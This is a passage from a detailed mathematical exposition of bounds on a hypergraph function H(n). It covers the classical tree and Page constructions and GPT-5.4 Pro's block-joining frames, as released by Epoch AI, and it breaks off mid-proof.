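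GPT-5.4 Pro's construction also uses the reciprocals of the same binomial coefficients, according to the transcript that Epoch AI released. Brian said in comments published by Epoch AI that the solution "in some sense mirrors the intricacy of our upper-bound construction". The computer-checked proof in *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* covers only the lower bound, so the conclusion that H(n) grows like n ln n also depends on the upper bound, which the deletion argument makes easy to check by hand.

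### Large witnesses need vertices of high degree

The deletion argument can also be adapted to hypergraphs in which no vertex lies in more than r edges. Cervenjak and colleagues sort the edges into about r²/ε groups, where ε is a small number that limits the error. They place each edge in the group where it overlaps least with the vertices that the group covers exactly once. They then apply the deletion argument, treating each group as one large edge. Few vertices are lost to overlaps within a group, and the number of groups depends on r, not on the number of edges. With a suitable ε, this bounds the number of vertices by about 2n ln r for large r, where the factor of 2 comes from the square in r².

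A witness with about n ln n vertices can satisfy this only if ln r is at least about half of ln n, so some of its vertices must lie in roughly √n edges or more. Cervenjak and colleagues prove a similar bound with the size of the largest edge in place of r, so such a witness must also have an edge with roughly √n vertices or more.

### Rounding down at every step

Epoch AI's problem statement reports a consensus that improving either bound on H(n) would need a conceptual breakthrough. Jacob Page, a master's student of Brian's, raised the lower bound for most n in *Improved Bounds on a Combinatorial Problem* (2021) but kept n·h_n as the upper bound.

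For particular values of n, however, the deletion argument improves the upper bound almost for free. Cervenjak and colleagues state their theorem without rounding, but an edge can't have a fractional number of private vertices. When i edges remain, the one with the fewest has at most ⌊n/i⌋, so

H(n) ≤ ⌊n/1⌋ + ⌊n/2⌋ + ⌊n/3⌋ + … + ⌊n/n⌋.

Rounding every term can remove several vertices, whereas rounding n·h_n at the end removes less than one. Here are both bounds beside Brian and Larson's lower bound, k_n:

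| n | Lower bound k_n | Upper bound, each term rounded | Upper bound n·h_n, rounded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 6 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| 7 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 9 | 22 | 23 | 25 |
| 15 | 43 | 45 | 49 |
| 20 | 60 | 66 | 71 |

At n = 5, the rounded terms give H(5) = 10 immediately. Epoch AI states that this value follows from the general bounds, but n·h_n allows 11. Brian and Larson ruled out 11 vertices separately by showing that such a hypergraph would need an edge with five vertices, and then finding two or three edges with a count of at least 6.

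At n = 7, the bound contradicts Epoch AI's statement, which gives the value H(7) = 17 from Ostrea's computer search. Suppose a hypergraph with budget 7 had 17 vertices. We can make it economical, which leaves at most seven edges. If there are seven, deleting them in the order described above uncovers at most 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 7 vertices. These add up to 16, so at least one vertex would still be covered with no edges left, which is impossible. With fewer edges, the total is smaller. So H(7) is at most 16, and since k_7 is 16, H(7) = 16. Any 17-vertex example from the search must break one of the conditions. The same argument shows that H(8) = 20.

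These values also settle two cases of the problem about ideals. I(8) lies between k_7 + 1 and H(7) + 1, which are both 17, so I(8) is 17. The earlier, higher value of H(7) would also have allowed 18. The same argument shows that I(9) is 21.

For n = 20, the upper bound drops from 71 to 66. Epoch AI's single challenge asks for a hypergraph with 66 vertices, the largest number the new bound allows. For infinite series, the new bound means that given any 67 conditionally convergent series, some single set sends at least 21 of them to infinity. The earlier bound required 72 series.

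For large n, rounding down improves only the second term of the bound. The sum of the rounded terms equals the total number of divisors of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, because ⌊n/i⌋ is how many of those numbers are multiples of i. Dirichlet estimated this total at about n ln n + 0.154n, compared with about n ln n + 0.577n for the unrounded sum. Brian and Larson conjectured in 2019 that n ln n is the correct leading term.

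## What was the best construction before March 2026?

The best general lower bound on H(n) came from a construction that Jacob Page found in 2021. Page's hypergraphs are always at least as large as the trees that Brian and Larson published in 2019, and for most values of n they are larger. Both constructions give a lower bound with a leading term of about 0.72 n ln n.

### Trees with paths as edges

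Brian and Larson draw their hypergraph for budget n as a tree, T_n, whose dots are the vertices. T_1 is a single vertex. For larger n, T_n has a stem of ⌊n/2⌋ vertices in a line, with two smaller trees, T_⌊n/2⌋ and T_⌊(n+1)/2⌋, attached to the top. Each edge of the hypergraph consists of all the vertices on the path from the bottom of the stem to one of the tips. T_n has n tips, so the hypergraph has n edges.

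For n = 4, the main stem has two vertices. The tree forks above it into two copies of T_2, each with a stem of one vertex and two tips. This is the eight-vertex hypergraph from the first section. Vertices 4 and 5 are the main stem, vertex 3 carries tips 1 and 2, and vertex 6 carries tips 7 and 8. The paths to tips 1, 2, 7 and 8 are the edges A, B, C and D.

To see that T_n stays within its budget, suppose that the two smaller trees stay within theirs, which add up to n. There are three kinds of selection:

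- If the selected paths enter both smaller trees, every stem vertex lies in at least two of them and doesn't count. The smaller trees contribute at most n.
- If two or more paths all enter the same smaller tree, the stem again doesn't count, and the total is at most ⌊(n+1)/2⌋.
- A single path has ⌊n/2⌋ stem vertices and at most ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ others, so at most n in all.

Adding up the stem and the two smaller trees gives the recurrence for the number of vertices:

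k_n = ⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋.

This proof doesn't depend on the smaller parts being trees. In the transcript that Epoch AI released, GPT-5.4 Pro gives the more general rule

H(a + b) ≥ H(a) + H(b) + min(a, b).

We can join any two witnesses with budgets a and b by adding min(a, b) new vertices that lie in every edge of both. For example, H(6) is 14, one more than k_6, so joining two 14-vertex witnesses gives 14 + 14 + 6 = 34 vertices for n = 12, while k_12 is 32. Joining two copies of the result gives 80 vertices for n = 24, while k_24 is 76. The advantage over k_n doubles whenever n does, so it stays at n/6. Better starting pieces therefore add a multiple of n to the bound and leave its leading term unchanged.

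### How fast the trees grow

When n is a power of two, the vertices of T_n are easy to count. The main stem has n/2 vertices, the two stems above it have n/4 each, the four above those have n/8 each, and so on. Every level of stems has n/2 vertices in total, and there are log₂ n levels. With the n tips, this gives

k_n = ½ n log₂ n + n.

For n = 16, the result is 32 + 16 = 48.

For every other n, k_n equals n plus the total number of 1s in the binary forms of the numbers from 0 to n − 1. For n = 5 these are 0, 1, 10, 11 and 100, which contain five 1s, so k_5 = 10. The formula holds because the number of 1s follows the same recurrence as k_n. Of the numbers from 0 to n − 1, ⌊n/2⌋ are odd and end in 1. Removing the last digit turns the odd numbers into the numbers from 0 to ⌊n/2⌋ − 1 and the even ones into those from 0 to ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ − 1.

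For large n, most numbers below n have about log₂ n binary digits, and on average about half of the digits are 1s. So k_n grows like ½ n log₂ n, which is about 0.72 n ln n. Brian and Larson prove the lower bound k_n > ½ n log₂ n − ½ n + ½ by induction.

The factor 0.72 also appears when we sort the vertices by degree. If n is a power of two, T_n has n vertices of degree 1 and n/2 of each degree 2, 4, 8, …, n, but none of any degree in between. The ideal profile from the previous section has n/k vertices of each degree k, so when d is large, about 0.69n vertices have degrees from just above d to 2d. The trees have only 0.5n in the same range, and 0.5/0.69 is about 0.72.

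### The exact values for small n

The published values of H(n) stop at n = 7:

| n | k_n | n·h_n, rounded down | Published H(n) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The bounds agree |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | The bounds agree |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | The bounds agree |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | The bounds agree |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 10 | A separate proof that 11 is impossible |
| 6 | 13 | 14 | 14 | Explicit examples |
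| 7 | 16 | 18 | 17 (should be 16) | A computer search |

Brian and Larson settled the first six cases. For n = 5, their proof supposes that a hypergraph with 11 vertices and budget 5 exists. Deleting unneeded edges leaves at most five edges, each with at most five vertices. If every edge had at most three vertices, the edges would have at most 15 places for the 11 vertices, so at least seven vertices would lie in just one edge. Selecting every edge would then count all of those vertices, exceeding the budget.

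So the largest edge, E, has four or five vertices. Every other edge has at most two vertices outside E, because an edge with three or more would miss at least three vertices of E, and selecting those two edges would give a count of at least 6. If E has four vertices, the other edges have at most eight places in total for the seven vertices outside E. At least six of those vertices therefore lie in exactly one of the other edges, so selecting every edge except E gives a count of at least 6, which is too high.

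That leaves the case where E has five vertices and six lie outside it. At most four edges cover those six, and each contains at most two of them, so two edges A and B contain disjoint pairs. If we select A, B and E, the count includes these four vertices and every vertex of E that is in neither A nor B, so at most one vertex of E is in neither. A and B therefore cover at least four vertices of E. Since each contains at most three vertices of E, at most two of the covered vertices lie in both A and B, and at least two lie in only one. If we select only A and B, the count is at least 4 + 2 = 6, which is a contradiction.

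For n = 6, Brian and Larson showed that 14 vertices are possible by drawing hypergraphs with six edges. A reader can check each one by going through its 64 selections. The preprint and the journal version show two examples, and the copy on Larson's website includes a third. Epoch AI's problem statement describes them as difficult to find but easy to check.

For n = 7, Epoch AI's value of 17 comes from Ostrea's search, a Java program written for an honours project. The deletion argument in the previous section shows that the correct value is 16, which the tree T_7 already reaches.

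### Page's construction

In a 2021 master's thesis, Page replaced the trees with a more symmetrical arrangement. The thesis describes it in terms of partially ordered sets, but for even n it is easier to picture the n edges as n/2 pairs around a circle. For n ≥ 4, write n as 2^r + m, where m is between 2 and 2^r + 1. The vertices are then as follows:

- Each edge has one private vertex.
- Each pair of edges shares one vertex.
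- For each of the lengths 2, 4, …, 2^(r−1), every run of that many neighbouring pairs shares one vertex, which lies in all the edges of the run.
- A further m vertices lie in every edge.

A run can start at n/2 places, so the total is n + r·n/2 + m. If n is odd, one of the pairs becomes a group of three edges, and ⌊n/2⌋ replaces n/2.

For n = 10, r is 3 and m is 2. The ten edges form five pairs. The construction has ten private vertices, plus five that each lie in one pair, five that each lie in two neighbouring pairs, five that each lie in four neighbouring pairs, and two that lie in every edge. The total is 27 vertices, compared with 25 for the tree.

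A single edge contains one private vertex, one vertex shared with its pair, two from runs of two pairs, four from runs of four pairs, and so on, plus the m vertices common to all edges. The total is 2^r + m, which equals n. If the selection has two or more edges, the m common vertices no longer count. Page proves that the number of other shared vertices that count is at most the number of edges left out. Each selected edge adds one private vertex, so the count is still at most n.

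The table compares Page's bound with k_n and with both forms of the upper bound from the previous section:

| n | Trees, k_n | Page | n·h_n, rounded at the end | Each term rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43 | 43 | 49 | 45 |
| 16 | 48 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| 18 | 53 | 56 | 62 | 58 |
| 20 | 60 | 64 | 71 | 66 |
| 30 | 101 | 104 | 119 | 111 |

The 64 vertices in Epoch AI's warm-up problem for n = 20 come from Page's bound. This bound is the same as the old one near powers of two and larger elsewhere. The improvement is often larger than the order of roughly log n that Epoch AI gives. At n = 86, for instance, Page's hypergraph has 366 vertices and the tree has 345. About a third of the way from one power of two to the next, the difference is close to n/4.

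Even so, the leading term is the same, because the number of different run lengths grows like log₂ n and each length contributes about n/2 vertices. As in the trees, almost all the shared vertices have degrees that are powers of two, with n/2 vertices of each such degree.

Page's hypergraphs are as large as possible for some small n. The upper bound with each term rounded down is 27 for n = 10, 29 for n = 11 and 41 for n = 14, and Page's construction reaches all three, so H(10) = 27, H(11) = 29 and H(14) = 41. The trees have 25, 28 and 39 vertices for the same n. Page's construction also has 14 vertices at n = 6, which gives another proof that H(6) = 14.

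### Why a computer search is not enough

Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10^163 candidates for 45 vertices and a budget of 15 is optimistic. It allows only edges of size 14 or 15, because the edges in the known witnesses for small n usually have n or n − 1 vertices. Allowing every size from 8 to 15 increases the number to about 7.1 × 10^164.

Many of these candidates are the same hypergraph with its vertices renumbered, so a good program could skip most of them. But 45 vertices can be numbered in only about 1.2 × 10^56 ways, so more than 10^107 different hypergraphs would remain.

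There might also have been nothing for the search to find, because 45 is the largest number that the rounded upper bound allows for n = 15.

Even for n = 7 and 18 vertices, there are about 10^29 ways to choose seven edges of size 6 or 7. Ostrea's program can't have checked them one by one overnight, so it must have ruled out large groups at once. For larger n, progress was more likely to come from a new pattern, as it had in Page's thesis.

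### Why the lower bound looked like the weak one

In the journal version of their paper, Brian and Larson (2021) repeated their conjecture that H(n) = n ln n + o(n log n), but they gave no argument for it in either version. In its problem statement, Epoch AI later gave three reasons why the mathematicians who had followed the problem, including Larson, Jörg Brendle and Tristan van der Vlugt, thought the lower bound would be easier to improve.

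One reason was that the upper bound was much harder to prove, while the proof of the lower bound felt "coarse and inefficient". That difficulty turned out to be weak evidence, because the deletion argument published in 2024 proves the same upper bound in a few lines.

Another was that k_n appeared to be too small at both n = 6 and n = 7. But H(7) is 16, which equals k_7, so for n up to 8, k_n is too small only at n = 6.

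The third and strongest was Page's thesis, which showed that better constructions exist for most n. However, Page's improvements were at most proportional to n, so they gave no direct evidence about the leading term.

Another reason is that Brian and Larson designed the trees for I(n), the problem about pairs of ideals, and obtained the bound on H(n) as a corollary. For I(n), each path becomes two partial functions that label its vertices + or −. Both functions label a vertex below the tip according to which way the path turns at the next fork, but one labels the tip + and the other labels it −. A vertex now counts whenever all the selected functions that label it agree, even if there are several.

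In the eight-vertex tree, the paths A and B turn the same way at the top of the main stem, so they give the same labels to the stem vertices 4 and 5. If we select one function for each path, vertices 4 and 5 count along with the tips 1 and 2, for a total of 4. In the hypergraph, A and B have an exactly-once count of 2, because vertices 4 and 5 lie in both.

The same thing happens in larger trees. Suppose n is a power of two and we select at most one function for each path. If all the selected paths enter the same half of the tree, their labels agree on the whole main stem, which adds n/2 to the count. If they enter both halves, the stem labels conflict, but the second half adds n/2 instead. By induction, every such nonempty selection has a count of exactly n. The trees therefore use the whole budget in the problem about ideals.

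In the hypergraph problem, two edges chosen at random from a large tree leave about a third of the budget unused on average. About half the time, they separate at the first fork and their count is n. Otherwise they share the whole main stem and their count is at most n/2. The average count is about 2n/3.

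## How did GPT-5.4 Pro first beat the old bound?

Brian and Larson's trees divide the budget in two at every step. GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer to the full problem also builds large hypergraphs out of smaller ones, but it can join four at once. For large n, its hypergraphs have about 8% more vertices than the trees. At n = 15, where the task required an improvement, its hypergraph has 44 vertices and the tree has 43.

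### A rule for joining blocks

The answer, which opens the transcript that Epoch AI released, starts with a general way to combine hypergraphs. It takes t smaller hypergraphs, called *blocks*, no two of which share a vertex, and where block i stays within a budget n_i. It then adds *connecting vertices*. Each has a *support*, a set of two or more blocks, and lies in every edge of those blocks and in no other edge. For example, in the three-vertex hypergraph with edges {a, c} and {b, c}, a and b are blocks of one vertex each, and c is a connecting vertex whose support is both blocks.

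Connecting vertices help by making the hypergraph larger, but too many of them will push some selection over the limit. The target total budget is n_1 + … + n_t, the sum of the blocks' budgets.

Let P be any selection of edges from the combined hypergraph. A block is *idle* if P contains none of its edges, *active* if P contains exactly one, and *crowded* if P contains two or more. The vertices that P covers exactly once are of two kinds, and we can bound the number of each separately.

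An idle block contributes none of its own vertices. An active or crowded block contributes at most its budget, n_i, because that limit holds for the block on its own and the connecting vertices don't affect how its edges overlap. So the blocks' own vertices use at most the budgets of the active and crowded blocks, and the idle blocks' budgets are left over.

A connecting vertex lies in every edge of its support. If the support includes two active blocks or a crowded block, at least two edges of P contain the vertex, so it doesn't count. If all the blocks in the support are idle, no edge of P contains the vertex. So the vertex counts only when its support consists of one active block and one or more idle blocks.

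The selection stays within the total budget as long as the number of connecting vertices that count is no larger than the leftover budget of the idle blocks. Dropping all but one of the selected edges in each crowded block can only make this condition harder to meet, because the idle blocks stay the same, every connecting vertex that counted still counts, and others may start to count. So we only need to check selections without crowded blocks.

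A *frame* is a pattern that specifies how many connecting vertices each set of blocks receives and that passes this test:

*For every nonempty set of active blocks, with all the other blocks idle, the number of connecting vertices whose support contains exactly one active block is at most the sum of the idle blocks' budgets.*

The argument above proves that if a frame joins blocks that stay within their budgets n_1, …, n_t, then the combined hypergraph stays within n_1 + … + n_t. This is the *substitution lemma* in the transcript.

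The test in the transcript is slightly longer, with separate inequalities for the cases where some blocks are crowded, but it is equivalent. Four blocks require only 15 inequalities, however many edges they contain. The lemma's only condition on the inside of a block is its budget. A block can be any witness, including one built with the lemma, so repeating the construction can reach any size.

### Two blocks give back the trees

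With two blocks of budgets a and b, the only possible support is both blocks. If only one block is active, every connecting vertex counts, and the leftover budget is that of the other block. If both are active, no connecting vertex counts. The test therefore allows at most min(a, b) connecting vertices. This is the joining rule from the previous section. Splitting n as evenly as possible turns it into Brian and Larson's recurrence for k_n, with the connecting vertices as the stem of the tree.

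No frame on two blocks can have more, so improving the leading term required joining more than two blocks at a time.

### Thirteen connecting vertices for four blocks

The model's main gadget joins four blocks with a budget of 3 each, for a total budget of 12. It has 13 connecting vertices:

- one for each of the six pairs of blocks,
- one for each of the four triples,
- three whose support is all four blocks.

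Since the blocks all have the same budget and play the same role, only the number of active blocks matters.

With one active block, a connecting vertex counts if its support contains that block. Three vertices supported on pairs of blocks count, as do three supported on triples and the three that belong to all four blocks. The total is 9, which equals the leftover budget of the three idle blocks.

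With two active blocks, four pairs and two triples contain exactly one active block. Each of these triples consists of one active block and both idle ones. The vertices that belong to all four blocks no longer count, because each lies in two selected edges. The total is 6, which equals the leftover budget of the two idle blocks.

With three active blocks, only the three pairs that include the idle block count. No triple counts, because each contains at least two active blocks. The total is 3, which again equals the leftover budget. With four active blocks, no connecting vertex counts and the leftover budget is 0.

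The trees would join the same four blocks in two rounds. Blocks 1 and 2 would share three connecting vertices, blocks 3 and 4 would share another three, and six more would belong to all four blocks, which is 12 in total. Here are the two patterns side by side:

| Active blocks | Leftover budget | Connecting vertices that count, two rounds of halving | Connecting vertices that count, 13-vertex frame |
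|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One of 1 and 2, one of 3 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Any three | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trees leave budget unused only when both active blocks lie in the same half. In his comments on the model's complete solution, which Epoch AI published, Brian describes it as removing "an inefficiency in our lower-bound construction". For four blocks, that inefficiency appears in the second row.

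We can't use up the spare 6 just by adding vertices to the older pattern, because each block already belongs to the supports of nine connecting vertices, the most that the first row allows. The four blocks therefore have 36 memberships in total, and each connecting vertex uses one for every block in its support. The only way to fit in more vertices is to give some of them smaller supports.

In the 13-vertex frame, four triples (vertices in three blocks) replace three of the six vertices that belonged to all four blocks. Both groups use 12 memberships, so this gains one vertex without making the first row worse. The model also spreads out the six pairs (vertices in two blocks), putting one on each possible pair of blocks. If it had left three on blocks 1 and 2 and three on blocks 3 and 4, eight connecting vertices would count when blocks 1 and 3 are active, which exceeds the limit of 6.

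Thirteen is also the maximum. If each block is a single edge with three vertices of its own, any frame produces a hypergraph with four edges and a budget of 12. By the deletion argument for the upper bound, this hypergraph has at most 12·h_4 = 25 vertices. The blocks contain 12 of them, leaving at most 13 others.

### Budgets that are not multiples of 12

Two frames on the same blocks can be added together. Their numbers of connecting vertices and their budgets both add up, so every inequality in the test still holds. Using the 13-vertex frame q times therefore joins four blocks of budget 3q with 13q connecting vertices, which covers n = 12q.

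For other values of n, the four budgets can't all be equal multiples of 3. The model writes n = 12q + r, with r between 0 and 11, and shares out the remainder r as evenly as possible among the four blocks. It then adds a small correction frame that makes use of the extra budget:

| Remainder r | Extra budget for blocks 1, 2, 3, 4 | Supports of the extra connecting vertices | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
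| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 34 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 234 twice | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Each triple once | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 123; 1234 three times | 4 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 12, 34, 123, 124; 1234 twice | 6 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 23, 24, 34, 123; 1234 twice | 6 |
| 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Each triple twice | 8 |
| 9 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 12, 13, 23; each triple once; 1234 twice | 9 |
| 10 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | Those for 4 and 6 together | 10 |
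| 11 | 2, 3, 3, 3 | Those for 4 and 7 together | 10 |

In the third column, 34 stands for a connecting vertex that belongs to blocks 3 and 4, and so on.

For r = 3, blocks 2, 3 and 4 each receive one extra unit of budget, and the correction is two connecting vertices that belong to all three blocks. If exactly one of these blocks is active, both vertices count, and the other two blocks have two extra units left over between them. If two or three are active, neither vertex counts. Block 1 has no extra budget and makes no difference. The transcript leaves the other rows as finite checks of at most 15 inequalities each, and all the inequalities hold.

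The corrections also work alone, with q = 0. For n = 6, the blocks have budgets 1, 1, 2 and 2 and contain 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 vertices. Six connecting vertices bring the total to 14, which equals H(6) and beats the tree's 13. For n = 9, the blocks have budgets 2, 2, 2 and 3, and with nine connecting vertices the total is 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 9 = 23. Both the trees and Page's construction have 22. The upper bound with each term rounded down is also 23, so this example settles another exact value, H(9) = 23.

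### The 44 vertices for n = 15

Since 15 = 12 + 3, the model uses the 13-vertex frame once and adds the correction for remainder 3. The blocks have budgets 3, 4, 4 and 4. Block 1 is the five-vertex tree T_3, and each of the others is a copy of the eight-vertex hypergraph from the first section. There are 13 + 2 = 15 connecting vertices, so the total is

5 + 3 × 8 + 15 = 44.

The corrected frame has one connecting vertex for each pair, one for each triple that includes block 1, three for the triple 234, and three for all four blocks. These are the cases to check:

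| Active blocks | Connecting vertices that count | Leftover budget |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 9 | 12 |
| One of blocks 2, 3, 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Block 1 and one other | 8 | 8 |
| Two of blocks 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Block 1 and two others | 3 | 4 |
| Blocks 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |

By the substitution lemma, no selection covers more than 15 vertices exactly once, so H(15) ≥ 44.

For example, suppose a selection contains only one edge of block 2 and two edges of block 3, so that block 3 is crowded. The edge of block 2 covers four of that block's own vertices, and the two edges of block 3 cover at most four of that block's own vertices exactly once. The connecting vertices that count are the three whose supports contain block 2 but not block 3, namely those with supports 12, 24 and 124. The total is therefore at most 4 + 4 + 3 = 11.

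For the tree T_15, two rounds of halving produce blocks with the same four budgets (3, 4, 4 and 4). These blocks have 29 vertices in total, but there are only 14 connecting vertices. The new construction has one more connecting vertex, which accounts for the whole improvement at n = 15.

The new hypergraph has 15 edges, because its blocks have 3, 4, 4 and 4 edges. Each edge of the eight-vertex blocks gains 11 connecting vertices, for a total of 15. The edges of block 1 gain nine, for totals of 11, 12 and 12. A computer search limited to edges of 14 or 15 vertices, as in Epoch AI's most optimistic estimate, would have missed this hypergraph.

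### A fixed factor for every n from 15 on

One extra vertex at n = 15 doesn't solve the full problem, which requires an advantage over k_n by the same factor for all larger n. To get it, the model repeats the construction. Let A_n be the number of vertices it produces for budget n. It starts with A_1 = 1. For every larger n it compares two ways of building the hypergraph and keeps the larger:

- split n into two nearly equal parts and join them with ⌊n/2⌋ connecting vertices, as in the trees;
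- for n ≥ 4, split n into four nearly equal parts and join them with the four-block frame.

The values of A_n for n = 1 to 16 are 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20, 23, 26, 29, 34, 36, 40, 44 and 49. A four-way split first beats halving at n = 6. Halving is still better for some larger n, such as n = 12, where it gives 34 vertices and the four-way split gives 33.

The comparison with k_n is easiest when we write n = 4m + r, where r is now the remainder on division by 4. Both two rounds of halving and one four-way split divide n into parts of size m and m + 1. They differ only in the number of connecting vertices:

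| r | Two rounds of halving | Four-block frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4m | 4m + ⌊m/3⌋ |
| 1 | 4m | 4m + ⌊(m+1)/3⌋ |
| 2 | 4m + 1 | 4m + 1 + ⌊(m+2)/3⌋ |
| 3 | 4m + 2 | 4m + 2 + ⌊m/3⌋ |

So each four-way split adds about m/3 more vertices than the trees would.

The model proves that A_n ≥ (57/56)·k_n for all n ≥ 15. It checks n = 15 to 59 directly and uses induction for n ≥ 60. In the induction step, all four parts are at least 15, so each block has at least 57/56 times as many vertices as the corresponding tree. The number of connecting vertices must also be larger by this factor. This requires at most (4m + 2)/56 extra vertices, or roughly m/14, and the frame provides at least ⌊m/3⌋. In the smallest case, m = 15, just over one extra vertex is needed and the frame provides at least five.

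The factor 57/56 comes from the direct check. Among n = 15 to 59, the ratio A_n/k_n is smallest at n = 32, where it is 114/112 = 57/56. Both methods give 114 there, halving as 16 + 49 + 49 and the four-way split as 4 × 20 + 34. This construction can't give a larger constant for every n ≥ 15, but *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* verifies a later version with the factor 26/25.

The required Python program first computes A_1 to A_n, recording which split was better each time. It then follows the recorded splits to build the blocks and adds the connecting vertices. Every hypergraph it returns has exactly n edges, because the smallest blocks each have one vertex and one edge, and joining blocks creates no new edges. For n = 100 the output has 444 vertices, compared with k_100 = 416. The running time is proportional to the size of the output, so the ten-minute limit was not a problem.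 The program doesn't need to check every selection because of the substitution lemma.

### The advantage grows to 13/12

The guaranteed factor of 57/56 is an improvement of less than 2%, but this is the worst case, at n = 32. When next asked in the transcript how the construction grows, the model answered that the ratio of A_n to k_n tends to 13/12, an advantage of about 8.3%.

For large n, one four-way split adds about 13n/12 connecting vertices, and two rounds of halving add about n. At the next stage there are four blocks of size n/4, which together add another 13n/12, and the same happens at every stage after that. Dividing by 4 repeatedly takes n down to 1 in about ½ log₂ n stages, so

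A_n = (13/24)·n log₂ n + O(n),

where O(n) stands for an error of at most a constant times n. In natural logarithms, the leading term is about 0.78 n ln n, up from 0.72 n ln n for the trees.

When n is a power of 4, the recurrence has an exact solution:

A_n = (13/24)·n log₂ n + (8/9)·n + 1/9.

The corresponding formula for the trees is k_n = ½·n log₂ n + n. The model's linear term is slightly smaller, so the ratio takes a long time to approach 13/12:

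| n | k_n | A_n | A_n / k_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 49 | 1.021 |
| 64 | 256 | 265 | 1.035 |
| 256 | 1,280 | 1,337 | 1.045 |
| 1,024 | 6,144 | 6,457 | 1.051 |

Even at n = 4^10, which is a little over a million, the ratio is only about 1.066.

The coefficient 13/24 is specific to joining four blocks at a time, and frames on more blocks can raise it further.

### Why it still lost to Page at n = 20

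The full problem measures progress against k_n, not against Page's better bound, and for some n Page's construction has more vertices than the model's first answer:

| n | Trees, k_n | Page | First answer, A_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43 | 43 | 44 |
| 16 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| 17 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 18 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| 19 | 56 | 58 | 58 |
| 20 | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| 21 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| 22 | 67 | 72 | 71 |
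| 23 | 71 | 74 | 75 |
| 24 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| 25 | 79 | 82 | 84 |

Epoch AI lists Page's values for n = 15 to 30. In that range, the model's hypergraph is larger for six values of n, Page's is larger for five, and they tie for five.

At n = 20, four blocks of budget 5 contain 40 vertices, and the frame adds 13 + 8 = 21, for a total of 61. Halving does slightly better, joining two 26-vertex blocks of budget 10 with ten connecting vertices for a total of 62. The first answer met the conditions of the full problem, but at n = 20 it falls short of both Epoch AI's warm-up target of 64 vertices and the single challenge's target of 66.

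The recurrence falls short at n = 20 because its blocks are too small. It gives only 26 vertices for budget 10, but H(10) is 27, and Page's construction reaches it. Joining two of Page's 27-vertex hypergraphs with ten connecting vertices gives 27 + 27 + 10 = 64, which equals Page's bound for n = 20. The lemma permits this substitution, but the model's program starts from single vertices and uses no outside examples.

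The model's hypergraph eventually becomes larger than Page's because its size has a better leading term. The last n for which Page's hypergraph is larger is 84, where it has 356 vertices and the model's has 355. At n = 256, the model's has 1,337 vertices and Page's has 1,280.

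## How does the construction reach the upper bound's leading term?

Joining four blocks at a time gives a leading term of about 0.78 n ln n. Later in the transcript that Epoch AI released, GPT-5.4 Pro extends the method to any number of blocks, t. As t grows, the coefficient of n ln n rises towards 1, the coefficient in the upper bound. This proves Brian and Larson's 2019 conjecture.

### A frame for any number of blocks

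Take t blocks that all have the same budget b. For every set of s blocks, with s from 2 to t, the model adds

b / C(t−1, s−1)

connecting vertices whose support is exactly that set. The name *Lubell frame* for this pattern comes from *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*. It presumably refers to David Lubell, who used reciprocals of binomial coefficients as weights in a well-known 1966 proof about families of sets.

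The number of vertices on each support has to be whole. The model therefore sets b = q·L_t, where q is any positive whole number and L_t is the least common multiple of C(t−1, 0), C(t−1, 1), …, C(t−1, t−1). For t = 5 these binomial coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so L_5 is 12. The table gives the smallest frames, with q = 1:

| Blocks, t | Budget of each block, L_t | Total budget | On each pair | On each triple | On each set of 4 | On each set of 5 | On all 6 | Connecting vertices in all |
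|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | | | | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 3 | | | 13 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 | | 77 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 87 |

For t = 2 the frame is the stem of Brian and Larson's trees, and for t = 4 it is the 13-vertex frame from the model's first answer. The last two rows have the same total budget, but six blocks allow ten more connecting vertices than five blocks do.

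With these weights, every block belongs to exactly b connecting vertices of each support size s. A block is in C(t−1, s−1) of the sets of s blocks, because the other s − 1 blocks in the set can be any of the remaining t − 1, and each of those sets has b / C(t−1, s−1) connecting vertices.

This also makes the connecting vertices easy to count. For support size s, the t blocks have t·b memberships between them, and each vertex uses s of them, so there are t·b/s such vertices. In the frame for t = 6, that means 30 vertices on pairs, 20 on triples, 15 on sets of four, 12 on sets of five and 10 on all six blocks. In general the total is

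t·b/2 + t·b/3 + … + t·b/t = t·b·(h_t − 1),

or t·q·L_t·(h_t − 1) with the model's choice of b.

### Why every selection stays within the budget

By the substitution lemma, we only need to check selections that take at most one edge from each block. Suppose a blocks are active and the other m = t − a are idle. A connecting vertex counts if its support contains exactly one active block, and the number of vertices that count must be at most m·b, the idle blocks' combined budget.

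Fix one active block. There are C(m, j) ways to choose j idle partners for it, and each resulting support has j + 1 blocks and therefore b / C(t−1, j) connecting vertices. With a choices for the active block, the number that count is

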